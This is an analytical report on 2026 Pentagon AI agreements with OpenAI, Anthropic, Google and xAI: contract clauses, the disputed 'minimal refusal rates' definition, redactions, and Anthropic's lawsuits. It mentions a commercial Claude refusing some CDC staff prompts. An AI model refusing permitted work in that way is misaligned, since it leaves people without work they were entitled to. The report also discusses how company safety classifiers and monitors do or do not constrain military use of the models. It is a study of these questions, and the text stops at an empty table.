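HigherGov's record still showed about $2 million on 31 March 2026, after both February documents, but the 90-day reporting delay may have hidden money the Pentagon committed in February. The record also lists the agreement as exempt from cost accounting standards, the federal rules on how contractors calculate their costs. Even the full text might therefore show what the Pentagon pays but not what the work costs OpenAI.

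OpenAI probably qualifies for a follow-on production deal without a new competition, because HigherGov lists its award as competed. But the HigherGov record still listed the agreement as a prototype when it was last updated. OpenAI moved onto classified networks through an amendment to that agreement, so the Pentagon did not need a separate production award to expand the work. Congress must be notified of a follow-on production deal above $100 million, but that requirement may not apply to an amended prototype agreement.

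### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

AI companies train their models to decline some requests, usually for safety reasons, and the share a model declines is its refusal rate. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. A military customer might want a model that accepts such requests.

The released text of P00003, a modification to OpenAI's 2025 agreement, includes a task called "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". The models were for "national security problem sets", which the visible text does not explain. The text defines mission models as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". It is disputed whether OpenAI ever agreed to this definition.

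On 6 February 2026, OpenAI and the government signed a form. According to The Intercept, the form indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded version of P00003.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI signed the version for classified networks. That version has a task with the same heading, but the government redacted all the text beneath it.

Before publication in September 2026, The Intercept asked the government whether the text with the refusal clause was final. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

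Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, then told The Intercept that the document might be a draft. He was unsure what it was or why the Pentagon had released it. He promised a full account but later stopped replying. Days after the withdrawal, the government's lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow.

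OpenAI gave the clearest denial. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had never agreed to language requiring minimal refusal rates. By his account, the Pentagon proposed the wording, OpenAI rejected it, and the Pentagon agreed to remove it. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson, said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

Bliss's statement would be true even if the phrase had been in force for three weeks in February before the later version replaced it, but Evans's rules that out. The lawyer's final position also supports OpenAI, though the same lawyer had first confirmed the opposite.

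There is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted this language, since OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed it. The evidence that OpenAI accepted it is weaker. The signed form and the lawyer's first answer suggest that it did. The Intercept had also requested only final documents, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. But an agency can release the wrong file, and the first confirmation may have relied on that same mistake. OpenAI's flat denial would also be easy to disprove with the executed text if it were false. A drafting mix-up is therefore plausible, but OpenAI or the Pentagon could have settled the matter by releasing the final P00003, and neither had done so when The Intercept published.

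The February form shows that the two sides signed something, but not which text they attached to it. A copy of the final modification together with the form would show this. Even an unredacted copy of the 27 February version would not be enough, because the parties could have changed the wording between the two dates.

The visible definition also leaves unclear what "minimal" would have required, since it gives no percentage, test questions or existing model for comparison. Khlaaf told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". A narrower reading is that the model should stop refusing ordinary military work while still blocking forbidden uses. The two readings are hard to tell apart from an overall refusal rate, because a model could refuse only one request in a thousand and still refuse every forbidden one, if such requests were rare. Other safeguards, such as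 human monitoring, can also remain in place when a model refuses very little.

Removing the phrase might not change the product either. OpenAI had openly offered custom national security models since June 2025, and the 27 February version kept the heading for the Mission Models task. Three days after The Intercept's articles, Vincent reported early Pentagon deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models. That report does not establish whether these were the Mission Models or how often they refuse requests.

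### What the government redacted

The redactions cover three parts of the agreements that would help outsiders most. The first is the description of deliverables added in later versions, which the government withheld on grounds of military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Readers can see that the projects grew, but not what the companies agreed to add.

The Mission Models task in OpenAI's 27 February version is also blank below its heading, even though the Pentagon had released part of the corresponding text in P00003. The later text may contain more sensitive details, or reviewers may have applied different standards to the two documents. The Intercept does not report whether the Pentagon consulted OpenAI before releasing either version.

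The third part is "System Oversight", a section in the 27 February version that the government withheld in full. The section might let OpenAI monitor how the military uses its model, require Pentagon staff to supervise the model's output, or set out how the two sides handle a suspected breach. These would give OpenAI very different amounts of control, and the heading alone does not show which, if any, the parties agreed on.

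The Intercept's articles give no specific legal ground for withholding this section or the Mission Models text. If The Intercept challenged the redactions in court, the Pentagon would have to justify removing each sentence.

Oversight terms matter because without them a company may know little about how the military uses its models. The Intercept recounts that when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know. Vivian Dong of LASST argued that the public should be able to see how the Pentagon uses this technology and under what limits.

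Anthropic, Google and xAI did not answer The Intercept's questions about their agreements. OpenAI said its signed agreement includes the red lines it had announced, which prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI has published some of the contract language to support this claim.

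## What does the contract language OpenAI published allow and forbid?

OpenAI has published eight sentences, about 260 words, of its agreement for classified networks. They let the Pentagon use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Most of the limits in them apply only where a law or Pentagon policy already sets one. The clauses added in March 2026 may go further, because they mention personal data that the government buys. OpenAI also describes several other protections, including control over its own technical safeguards, but has not published any clauses that establish them.

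### What OpenAI posted

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the deal on 27 February, and the company posted six sentences of contract language the next day. Many readers thought the wording still allowed domestic surveillance. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reports that Altman then asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to rework the wording. OpenAI posted two more sentences on 2 March. The two sides had not formally signed the new wording when Axios reported it.

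The rest of the post is OpenAI's own description of the deal. OpenAI presents its three red lines, on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, as flat bans, but the contract clauses are conditional.

OpenAI did not publish any definitions, rules for settling disputes, or provision on which clause prevails if two conflict. It also did not say what type of agreement it had signed. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), the procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman explains that the type affects what a company can do when the government breaks the terms. Papers from the FOIA lawsuit later showed that the deal amended OpenAI's 2025 other transaction agreement.

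When The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) went to press, OpenAI had answered reporters' requests for specific contract language only with links to Altman's earlier statements. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security chief, had promised a fuller explanation of the terms but later told a user on X that she did not feel "obligated to share contract language".

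### "All lawful purposes"

The first sentence of the published contract language allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", as long as the use fits the law, the military's operational requirements and established protocols for safety and oversight. The posted text defines none of these terms. The Pentagon normally sets its own operational requirements, so that phrase may not restrict it much. The protocols could be OpenAI's safeguards, the Pentagon's procedures or both.

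*All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the later clauses do not automatically override this broad permission. Courts often let a specific ban prevail over a general permission, which would help OpenAI. But several of the posted bans refer to existing law. If the law permits a use, those bans may not apply to it, and a court would have no conflict to resolve.

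### Autonomous weapons

The second sentence bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct" autonomous weapons, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where no such requirement exists, the clause does not prohibit this use.

General law on the use of force applies to every weapon, but *All Lawful Use* reported that no known act of Congress specifically regulated autonomous weapons. The main rules for them are in Directive 3000.09, a policy the Pentagon can change without Congress.

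The current version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The directive permits such weapons and requires the Pentagon to design them so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

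Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity to clarify a phrase carried over from the 2012 version. According to *All Lawful Use*, the US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can vary between weapons, between types of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon.

Human judgment is also a looser standard than human control. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding when and where to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets. If that satisfies the directive, the Pentagon could argue that its policy does not require human control of such a weapon and that OpenAI's ban therefore does not apply.

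The directive's firmer requirements concern approval and testing. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before the military fields them. The officials check, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Some human-supervised defensive systems, such as those that protect ships and bases from incoming attacks, are exempt. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

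The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities or unarmed vehicles. It would not apply to an AI agent that broke into an enemy's computer network on its own, so OpenAI's clause would restrict that use only if the agent counted as a weapon and another rule required human control.

The clause may also allow a model to help choose targets. Under the directive, software in a semi-autonomous weapon may identify and prioritise potential targets as long as an operator decides which ones to engage. A model that drafts a target list for an officer to approve is probably not directing a weapon "independently". The officer's review may be cursory, though. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) gives the example of Lavender, an Israeli system whose users spent less than a minute reviewing each target it generated.

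Bloomberg Government reported that in another Pentagon project, a $100 million prize challenge, OpenAI's models would translate spoken commands into digital instructions for drone swarms. The models would pass on a person's orders without directing the drones themselves, and OpenAI said this use complied with its usage policies.

The third posted sentence requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment, which largely repeats the directive. Including it in the contract could still help OpenAI, because skipping the tests would then breach the agreement as well as Pentagon policy.

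The ban on high-stakes automated decisions has a similar condition. The model may not "assume" such decisions if they require human approval "under the same authorities", meaning law, regulation or Pentagon policy. OpenAI cites social credit systems as an example of what its red line forbids, but the clause would stop the Pentagon from automating one only if an existing rule required a person to approve its decisions.

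### Surveillance in the February and March wording

OpenAI presented the March sentences as an addition, so the February ones presumably remain. The table compares their main surveillance terms.

| Term | February | March |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden activity | "Unconstrained monitoring" | "Domestic surveillance", explained as "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" |
| Intent | Not mentioned | "Intentionally" and "deliberate" |
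| Data | "Private information" | Includes "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" |
| People protected | US persons | US persons and nationals |
| Authorities named | Fourth Amendment, National Security Act, Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), Executive Order 12333, Pentagon directives | Fourth Amendment, National Security Act, FISA |

Much of the February wording restates existing legal duties. Intelligence work involving private information must comply with listed authorities, including the Fourth Amendment and Executive Order 12333. Laperruque, a surveillance specialist, points out that these authorities have not prevented very large surveillance programmes. Agencies relied on the executive order to collect data on millions of people, and on a provision of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade.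 Techdirt also attributed the problem with the clause to the authorities it cites.

The February ban covers only "unconstrained" monitoring. Almost any internal rule is a constraint, so the Pentagon could argue that a large programme with a few limits complies. The digital rights group EFF asked what "unconstrained" means and who decides.

The phrase "private information" left another gap. Data brokers sell records of people's locations, web browsing and finances, and Axios reported that the February wording would not have barred buying them. AI can combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of someone's life (Fortune, 2026).

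Asked on X whether the Pentagon could collect or analyse commercial data at scale, Mulligan replied that it had "no legal authority to do this". The Intercept showed that the government takes a different view. A declassified 2022 intelligence report describes the practice, including at the Pentagon. The Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' phone location data without a warrant, and the Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's lawyers had approved it.

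The March wording addresses this gap by naming commercially acquired data. It covers the purchase and "use" of the data, which suggests that the ban extends to analysis. This is an improvement, but how much the wording forbids depends on a few words.

#### "Intentionally" and "deliberate"

The government has long said that much of its surveillance of Americans is incidental, meaning it collects their data while looking for something else. Laperruque gives the example of the US Special Operations Command buying a Muslim prayer app's location data. The app had 98 million users. If 1% of them were American, the purchase would have included location data on nearly a million Americans without necessarily being an "intentional" effort to track them.

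Tillipman argues that the qualifier could make compliance depend on how the Pentagon describes a task, regardless of what the task reveals about Americans. The posted text does not define domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results or set special procedures for handling them, either of which would reduce this problem.

OpenAI could reply that an analyst who searches the data for a particular American is acting deliberately, even if the data was originally bought for another purpose. That is a natural reading of "use". But Laperruque notes that the government has long treated only the collection of data as surveillance, not later searches of data it already holds. "Tracking" and "monitoring" may be broad enough to cover those searches, though the laws the clause names do not generally define these words.

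Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that the Pentagon would probably not consider it surveillance to use the model to build dossiers on private citizens. Carson co-founded a political group that gets some of its funding from Anthropic.

#### "Consistent with applicable laws"

This phrase opens the first March sentence, and Tillipman sees two ways to read it. It may simply reinforce the ban by noting that the ban agrees with the law. Or it may limit the ban to surveillance that the law already forbids. The difference matters most for bulk analysis of bought data, which the government considers legal. The first reading could prohibit that analysis, while the second would probably allow it.

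Tillipman favours the reading that the contract bans only what was already illegal, because the agreement as a whole defines its limits by reference to legal authorities that the Pentagon interprets. The best argument that it bans more is the sentence about bought data, which would otherwise add little.

That sentence, however, describes what "the Department understands" the limitation to prohibit, instead of imposing a ban. The Pentagon would find it awkward to abandon a written understanding, but a direct prohibition would be clearer. A Pentagon official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", which suggests that the department did not think it had given up much.

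The clauses also protect only a limited group of people. FISA's definition of a US person covers citizens and permanent residents, but not most foreign students or visitors. If the contract uses the same definition, the ban would not cover surveillance of most foreign students and visitors inside the US.

OpenAI wrote in its summary that its tools "will not be used to conduct domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". This is a stronger promise than the clause it describes, because it omits the clause's qualifiers, including "intentionally".

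The last sentence of the February text forbids domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". The act generally bars the military from enforcing civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it. The clause allows the same exceptions, so it appears to add no new limit.

### Claims that go beyond the posted text

OpenAI's post makes further claims about the agreement, mostly in a list of questions and answers. The post quotes contract clauses to support few of these claims.

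| OpenAI's claim | Is there a posted clause? |
|---|---|
| The contract keeps today's laws and policies as its standard, even if they change | In part: one directive appears with its date |
| OpenAI has full control over its safety stack, the safeguards it runs around the model | No |
| The Pentagon can use the models only through the cloud | No |
| The agreement excludes intelligence agencies such as the NSA | No |
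| OpenAI can terminate if the government breaks the terms | No |
| OpenAI staff with security clearances are "in the loop" | No, but the version released under FOIA has a clause on deploying engineers |

#### Today's laws

OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today". The posted text supports this only for Directive 3000.09, which it cites with the date 25 January 2023 in the sentence about testing. The ban on directing weapons refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. If the Pentagon weakened the directive, OpenAI could argue that the 2023 testing rules still applied, but it would be harder to argue the same about human control.

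The surveillance clauses cite statutes by the year Congress passed them. Lawyers do this even when Congress has since amended the statute, so the years do not limit the clauses to the original text. Congress passed FISA in 1978, for example, but added Section 702, one of its most contested parts, in 2008.

Mulligan has said that OpenAI intended "all lawful use" to refer to the law at the time of signing. A national security law expert consulted for *All Lawful Use* was very sceptical that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed. A definition of "applicable law" elsewhere in the agreement could settle this, but OpenAI has not published one.

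#### Cloud-only deployment

OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need the model to run on an edge device (a computer on or near the weapon), which its agreement does not allow. *All Lawful Use* responds that a model in the cloud could steer a drone over a remote link, much as a human pilot does.

Both points have some merit. Cloud-only access rules out some designs, because a weapon that depends on a distant data centre may fail if an enemy jams its connection. Bloomberg Government noted that it also makes a system easier to cut off if something goes wrong. But cloud-only access does not make autonomous use impossible, as OpenAI's answer implies.

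#### Intelligence agencies

OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the company's services. It is unclear whether this affirmation is a binding term or only an assurance, and the contract text OpenAI posted contains no such clause. Carson told The Intercept that he did not believe the contract included one, because excluding these agencies would keep the models out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran.

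OpenAI's post says that serving these agencies would require "a new agreement", but Altman wrote on X that it would take a "follow-on modification" to the existing one. A modification would be easier to make than a new agreement, and the public might never see its wording.

Even a firm exclusion would not settle whether intelligence staff could use the system in a joint task force or have another part of the Pentagon run tasks for them, a question Laperruque raises. The February clauses contain rules for "intelligence activities", so the parties appear to expect some intelligence work by other units.

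OpenAI already had a customer close to the NSA when it announced the exclusion. The journalist Jack Poulson reported in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency* that a $3.5 million agreement with the military's cyber warfare command was active at the time. HigherGov lists it as a one-year deal for "AI platform training" that began in October 2025. Paul Nakasone, an OpenAI board member, previously led both Cyber Command and the NSA. The agreement does not contradict OpenAI's statement, since Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, but it shows that the exclusion may be narrow.

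#### Termination

OpenAI says it could terminate for a breach "as with any contract", but Tillipman explains that under a standard federal contract, a company in a dispute usually has to keep working and seek money later. The law behind that process does not cover other transaction agreements, so OpenAI's right to terminate depends on what it negotiated.

Termination would also come too late to prevent the misuse that prompted it. Tillipman adds that a company may not be able to terminate in practice, citing a Washington Post report that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude running if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

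### Are the technical safeguards more important?

OpenAI's best defence is that the contract's wording is only one layer of protection. A contract normally provides a remedy after someone has broken it, whereas a technical safeguard can block a forbidden request before the model acts on it. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud, which it says lets it operate and update classifiers (programs that screen for forbidden uses) and "independently verify" that no one has crossed its red lines. It also says it will not supply models without safety training.

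Tillipman criticizes the agreement but accepts that the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection available. OpenAI had taken a similar approach before. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reported that the company accepted an "all lawful uses" clause for the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal, but supplied the same ChatGPT it gave the public, with its standard guardrails.

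The defence depends on whether OpenAI is allowed to block a use that is lawful but crosses one of its red lines. If it is, the loopholes in the clauses matter much less, because the company can refuse requests that the clauses don't forbid. Otherwise, the safety stack can enforce little more than the law. *All Lawful Use* reports that Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, has suggested that the company is allowed to block such uses, but notes that OpenAI has not shown the part of the agreement that allows it.

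The Pentagon may not accept much blocking. Its January 2026 AI strategy called for models without company policies that limit lawful military use. The Pentagon also proposed the disputed wording on "minimal refusal rates", which OpenAI says it rejected. Altman told staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". Tillipman takes this as a sign that the government tolerates the safeguards but is not bound by them.

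The safeguards may also miss some misuse. A classifier can examine a request and the model's answer, but these may not show where a dataset came from or why an analyst wants it. OpenAI's engineers could supply some of that context. But the Pentagon has over 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff, as The Intercept points out, and OpenAI has not explained how its experts would oversee their use of its models.

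Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that OpenAI could clarify the matter only by releasing the contract. The clause giving OpenAI control over the safety stack would best support its defence, and the company could publish that clause alone without revealing how the safeguards work.

### The version released under FOIA

The Pentagon released a redacted version of the agreement dated 27 February, the day before OpenAI posted its first extracts. If OpenAI quoted the February clauses accurately, they should appear in that version, though some could be redacted, as the whole section on system oversight is. Neither of The Intercept's September articles quotes the clauses from the released text. The Intercept reports only that the wording ultimately allows any use the government considers legal, which is consistent with the first sentence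 OpenAI posted.

The parties agreed to the March clauses after 27 February, so the clauses would have to be in a later document. The Intercept does not report receiving one. It calls the 27 February version the "latest iteration" of the agreement, which could mean that the two sides never signed a further modification, or only that the Pentagon had not released one.

OpenAI has posted no contract language since 2 March. In September, the company told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflects its red lines, but it did not mention the conditions in the clauses. The statement shows that OpenAI still stands by its red lines, but not whether the Pentagon signed the March wording or has changed it since. The Pentagon's May announcement on classified networks, which included OpenAI, does not settle this either, because it did not mention the clauses.

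## What is known of the terms other companies accepted or refused?

The public knows more about the terms Anthropic refused than about the terms most of its competitors accepted. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon led to two lawsuits, and the government filed its correspondence with the company on a public court docket. Google and xAI reportedly accepted the Pentagon's standard of "any lawful use", but the text of their agreements for classified networks was still secret in September 2026. Little is public about the terms for Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Oracle and Reflection beyond a press release that names the companies.

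### The demand for "any lawful use"

The Pentagon asked Anthropic for an "any lawful use" clause in autumn 2025, during talks about whether to put Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. It wanted the clause to cover its contractors and subcontractors too, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In a memorandum on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all Pentagon contracts for AI services, describing the change as "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

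The Pentagon's main argument is that the president and the officials he appoints should decide how the military fights, within the limits of the law. It argues that a supplier that adds its own limits gains influence over operations for which it is not accountable. Hegseth wrote on 27 February that the president and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

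Another argument against the restrictions is practical, since an attack might leave no time to ask the company for an exception. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, negotiated with Anthropic. He later said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the restrictions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues more generally that commanders face uncertainty when the supplier of an essential technology keeps control over lawful uses of it. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed a brief supporting the government.

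This concern is reasonable for borderline uses, such as a defensive system that has to respond within seconds. The two sides could reduce the problem by agreeing on exceptions in advance. Michael went further and claimed that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage restrictions.

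### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its reasons for the two bans differed. It defended the warfare ban by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for this use and that a mistake could be very serious. That objection could weaken as models improve.

Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models could prevent the unintended collection, but they would not update the law. If the law is out of date, a clause that allows all lawful uses offers no protection, so the disagreement was hard to settle by rewording the contract.

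Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried to present the limits as technical advice, telling the Pentagon in January that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models and were "not second-guessing" its military expertise. In a public statement on 26 February, he accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its founding values, so the Pentagon had some basis for seeing them as a moral position as well as a technical one.

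Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This weakens the claim that Anthropic was trying to force its terms on the military, though replacing Claude quickly might have been difficult because the Pentagon was already using it on classified networks.

### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. The fullest public account comes from a sworn declaration by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute. According to Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

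Hegseth threatened that the Pentagon would either designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could let someone sabotage sensitive systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

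Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

The status of Anthropic's own $200 million agreement is less clear. In an April order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, the appeals court in Washington said the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with the company. But the government later argued in California that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended. The two statements may refer to different contracts, or a court order issued between them may have changed the contracts' status.

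### What the lawsuits disclosed

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. In the California case, the government had to produce its administrative record, the documents on which it based its decision, and it put the whole record on the public docket. The record includes emails in which Amodei and Michael exchanged draft contract language. In the other case, Anthropic filed a 422-page appendix, listed by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The FOIA lawsuit over the 2025 agreements produced a similar number of pages, but many were heavily redacted.

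The court papers show that Anthropic's earlier terms allowed a good deal of military and intelligence work. The Pentagon's suppliers had accepted a special usage policy with fewer restrictions than the public one. As of January 2026, the policy permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It had always banned the two uses that Anthropic later refused to allow.

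These terms reached the Pentagon at least partly through other companies. Michael's memorandum supporting the designation refers to Anthropic's terms of service in an "existing contract with our Prime contractor". A copy of Anthropic's direct agreement with the Pentagon might therefore leave out restrictions that applied to the version of Claude Pentagon staff were using.

The papers also contain unusually specific model-access details, mostly from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector:

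- Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores.
- The monitoring system cannot block a request or change the model's behaviour.
- Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model after deployment.
- The Pentagon and cloud providers test each new model before approving it for use.

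Anthropic therefore had firm contractual limits but no technical means of enforcing them. OpenAI's published clauses depend heavily on existing law, but the company says it controls the safeguards around its models. If both descriptions are accurate, comparing only the contract wording would mislead readers about how much control each company had.

A model's version also affects how often it refuses requests. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The government cited this incident as a reason to distrust Anthropic. Lin found no evidence in the record that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem.

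#### How close the two sides came

Negotiations continued after the designation. On 2 March Michael signed the memorandum calling Anthropic an unacceptable security threat. On 4 March he emailed Amodei, apparently with revised contract language attached, and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

In an internal memo that The Information published on 4 March, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had offered near the end of the talks to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk. If so, the final dispute was much narrower than the public argument about autonomous weapons suggested. But this is only one side's account, and Amodei harshly attacked the Pentagon and OpenAI in the same memo.

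Lin's order does not quote either restriction in full, so readers cannot tell from it how Anthropic defined "mass surveillance" or whether "lethal autonomous warfare" included weapons that act under human supervision. The drafts in the administrative record are the best place to look.

### Two cases with opposite results

The government used two laws against Anthropic, and each has its own route to court. The case in California concerns 10 U.S.C. 3252, a Pentagon procurement law, and the wider bans that Trump and Hegseth announced. The other case concerns 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security, and went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

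| Date in 2026 | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Lin temporarily blocks the designation and the bans | – |
| 8 April | – | Three judges refuse to suspend the other designation but speed up the case |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on all but one of its claims, though not against every agency | – |
| 25 September | – | The same three judges rule 2–1 for the Pentagon |
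| 13 October | – | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

MeriTalk reported that after the two spring rulings, the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from its contracts, while other agencies could keep working with the company. The D.C. Circuit had not yet decided whether the designation was legal. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of interfering with military technology during a war.

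In August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system. She read this as covering hidden interference, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to order military contractors to end all business with Anthropic.

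The government's technical argument changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic explained that it lacked the access to do this, the government argued instead that the company might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin noted that other software suppliers could do the same and that the Pentagon decided whether to install new models.

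The D.C. Circuit viewed the Pentagon's case much more favourably. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority opinion, in which Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use as a national security risk. Judge Neomi Rao agreed with Katsas, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

Differences between the laws partly explain the conflict. Section 4713 refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person", which is broader than "an adversary". Frazier argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its interpretation even though Congress had other kinds of threat in mind. The two courts also disagreed about whether the government had violated the Constitution, which the wording of the statutes cannot explain.

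The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the appeal as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the appeal, based on a small sample of three major cases since 2018.

Even if Anthropic won its case completely, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. Under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon can still choose another supplier by lawful means.

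### What Google and xAI reportedly accepted

xAI was the first of Anthropic's competitors to reach a reported deal for classified networks. Axios reported it on 23 February, four days before Anthropic's deadline. In a March letter to Elon Musk, published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026), six senators wrote that xAI had reportedly agreed "in principle" to an "any lawful use" standard. No clause from the agreement is public. Outsiders therefore do not know whether xAI asked for limits on surveillance or weapons, or which version of Grok it agreed to supply.

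The Information reported in late April, citing an unnamed source, that an agreement with Google would let the Pentagon use the company's models for any lawful government purpose. By that account, the agreement says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google would reportedly have no right to veto lawful operations and would help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

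If this account is accurate, Google's language on surveillance and weapons may be weaker than it appears. "Should not" can express an expectation without creating a duty, and "appropriate" is as vague here as in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The term on safety filters could matter more. OpenAI says it has full control over its safeguards, whereas Google would have to help change its safeguards when the Pentagon asked. Only the signed text could show whether Google can refuse a particular change.

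Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had "never raised" similar concerns. He did not name them, so this is weak evidence about any one company. It is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of its own talks. Three days after Hegseth's statement, OpenAI announced a deal that it said included limits on the same two uses.

### The other companies in the May announcement

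When the Pentagon announced the eight agreements for classified networks on 1 May, it said that using several suppliers would prevent "vendor lock", or dependence on a single company. Officials also hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections, according to a New York Times report that Warren cites in a letter to Hegseth.

According to the announcement, more than 1.3 million staff had already used the GenAI.mil portal, writing tens of millions of prompts in five months. Adoption was therefore fast, but these figures give no information about what the new agreements permit.

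It is unclear what some of the companies are supplying. SiliconANGLE notes that NVIDIA, best known for its chips, also offers development tools and a family of freely available language models. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle may only be hosting other developers' models. A restriction on how the Pentagon uses a model would mean something different in each deal.

Reflection is the most puzzling company on the list because it had not announced a commercial product by the time of the agreement. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded it in 2024, and it raised $2 billion in 2025. The Pentagon may have been buying early access to an unreleased model or arranging to use a future one.

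| Company | Officially documented | Reported from unnamed sources | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
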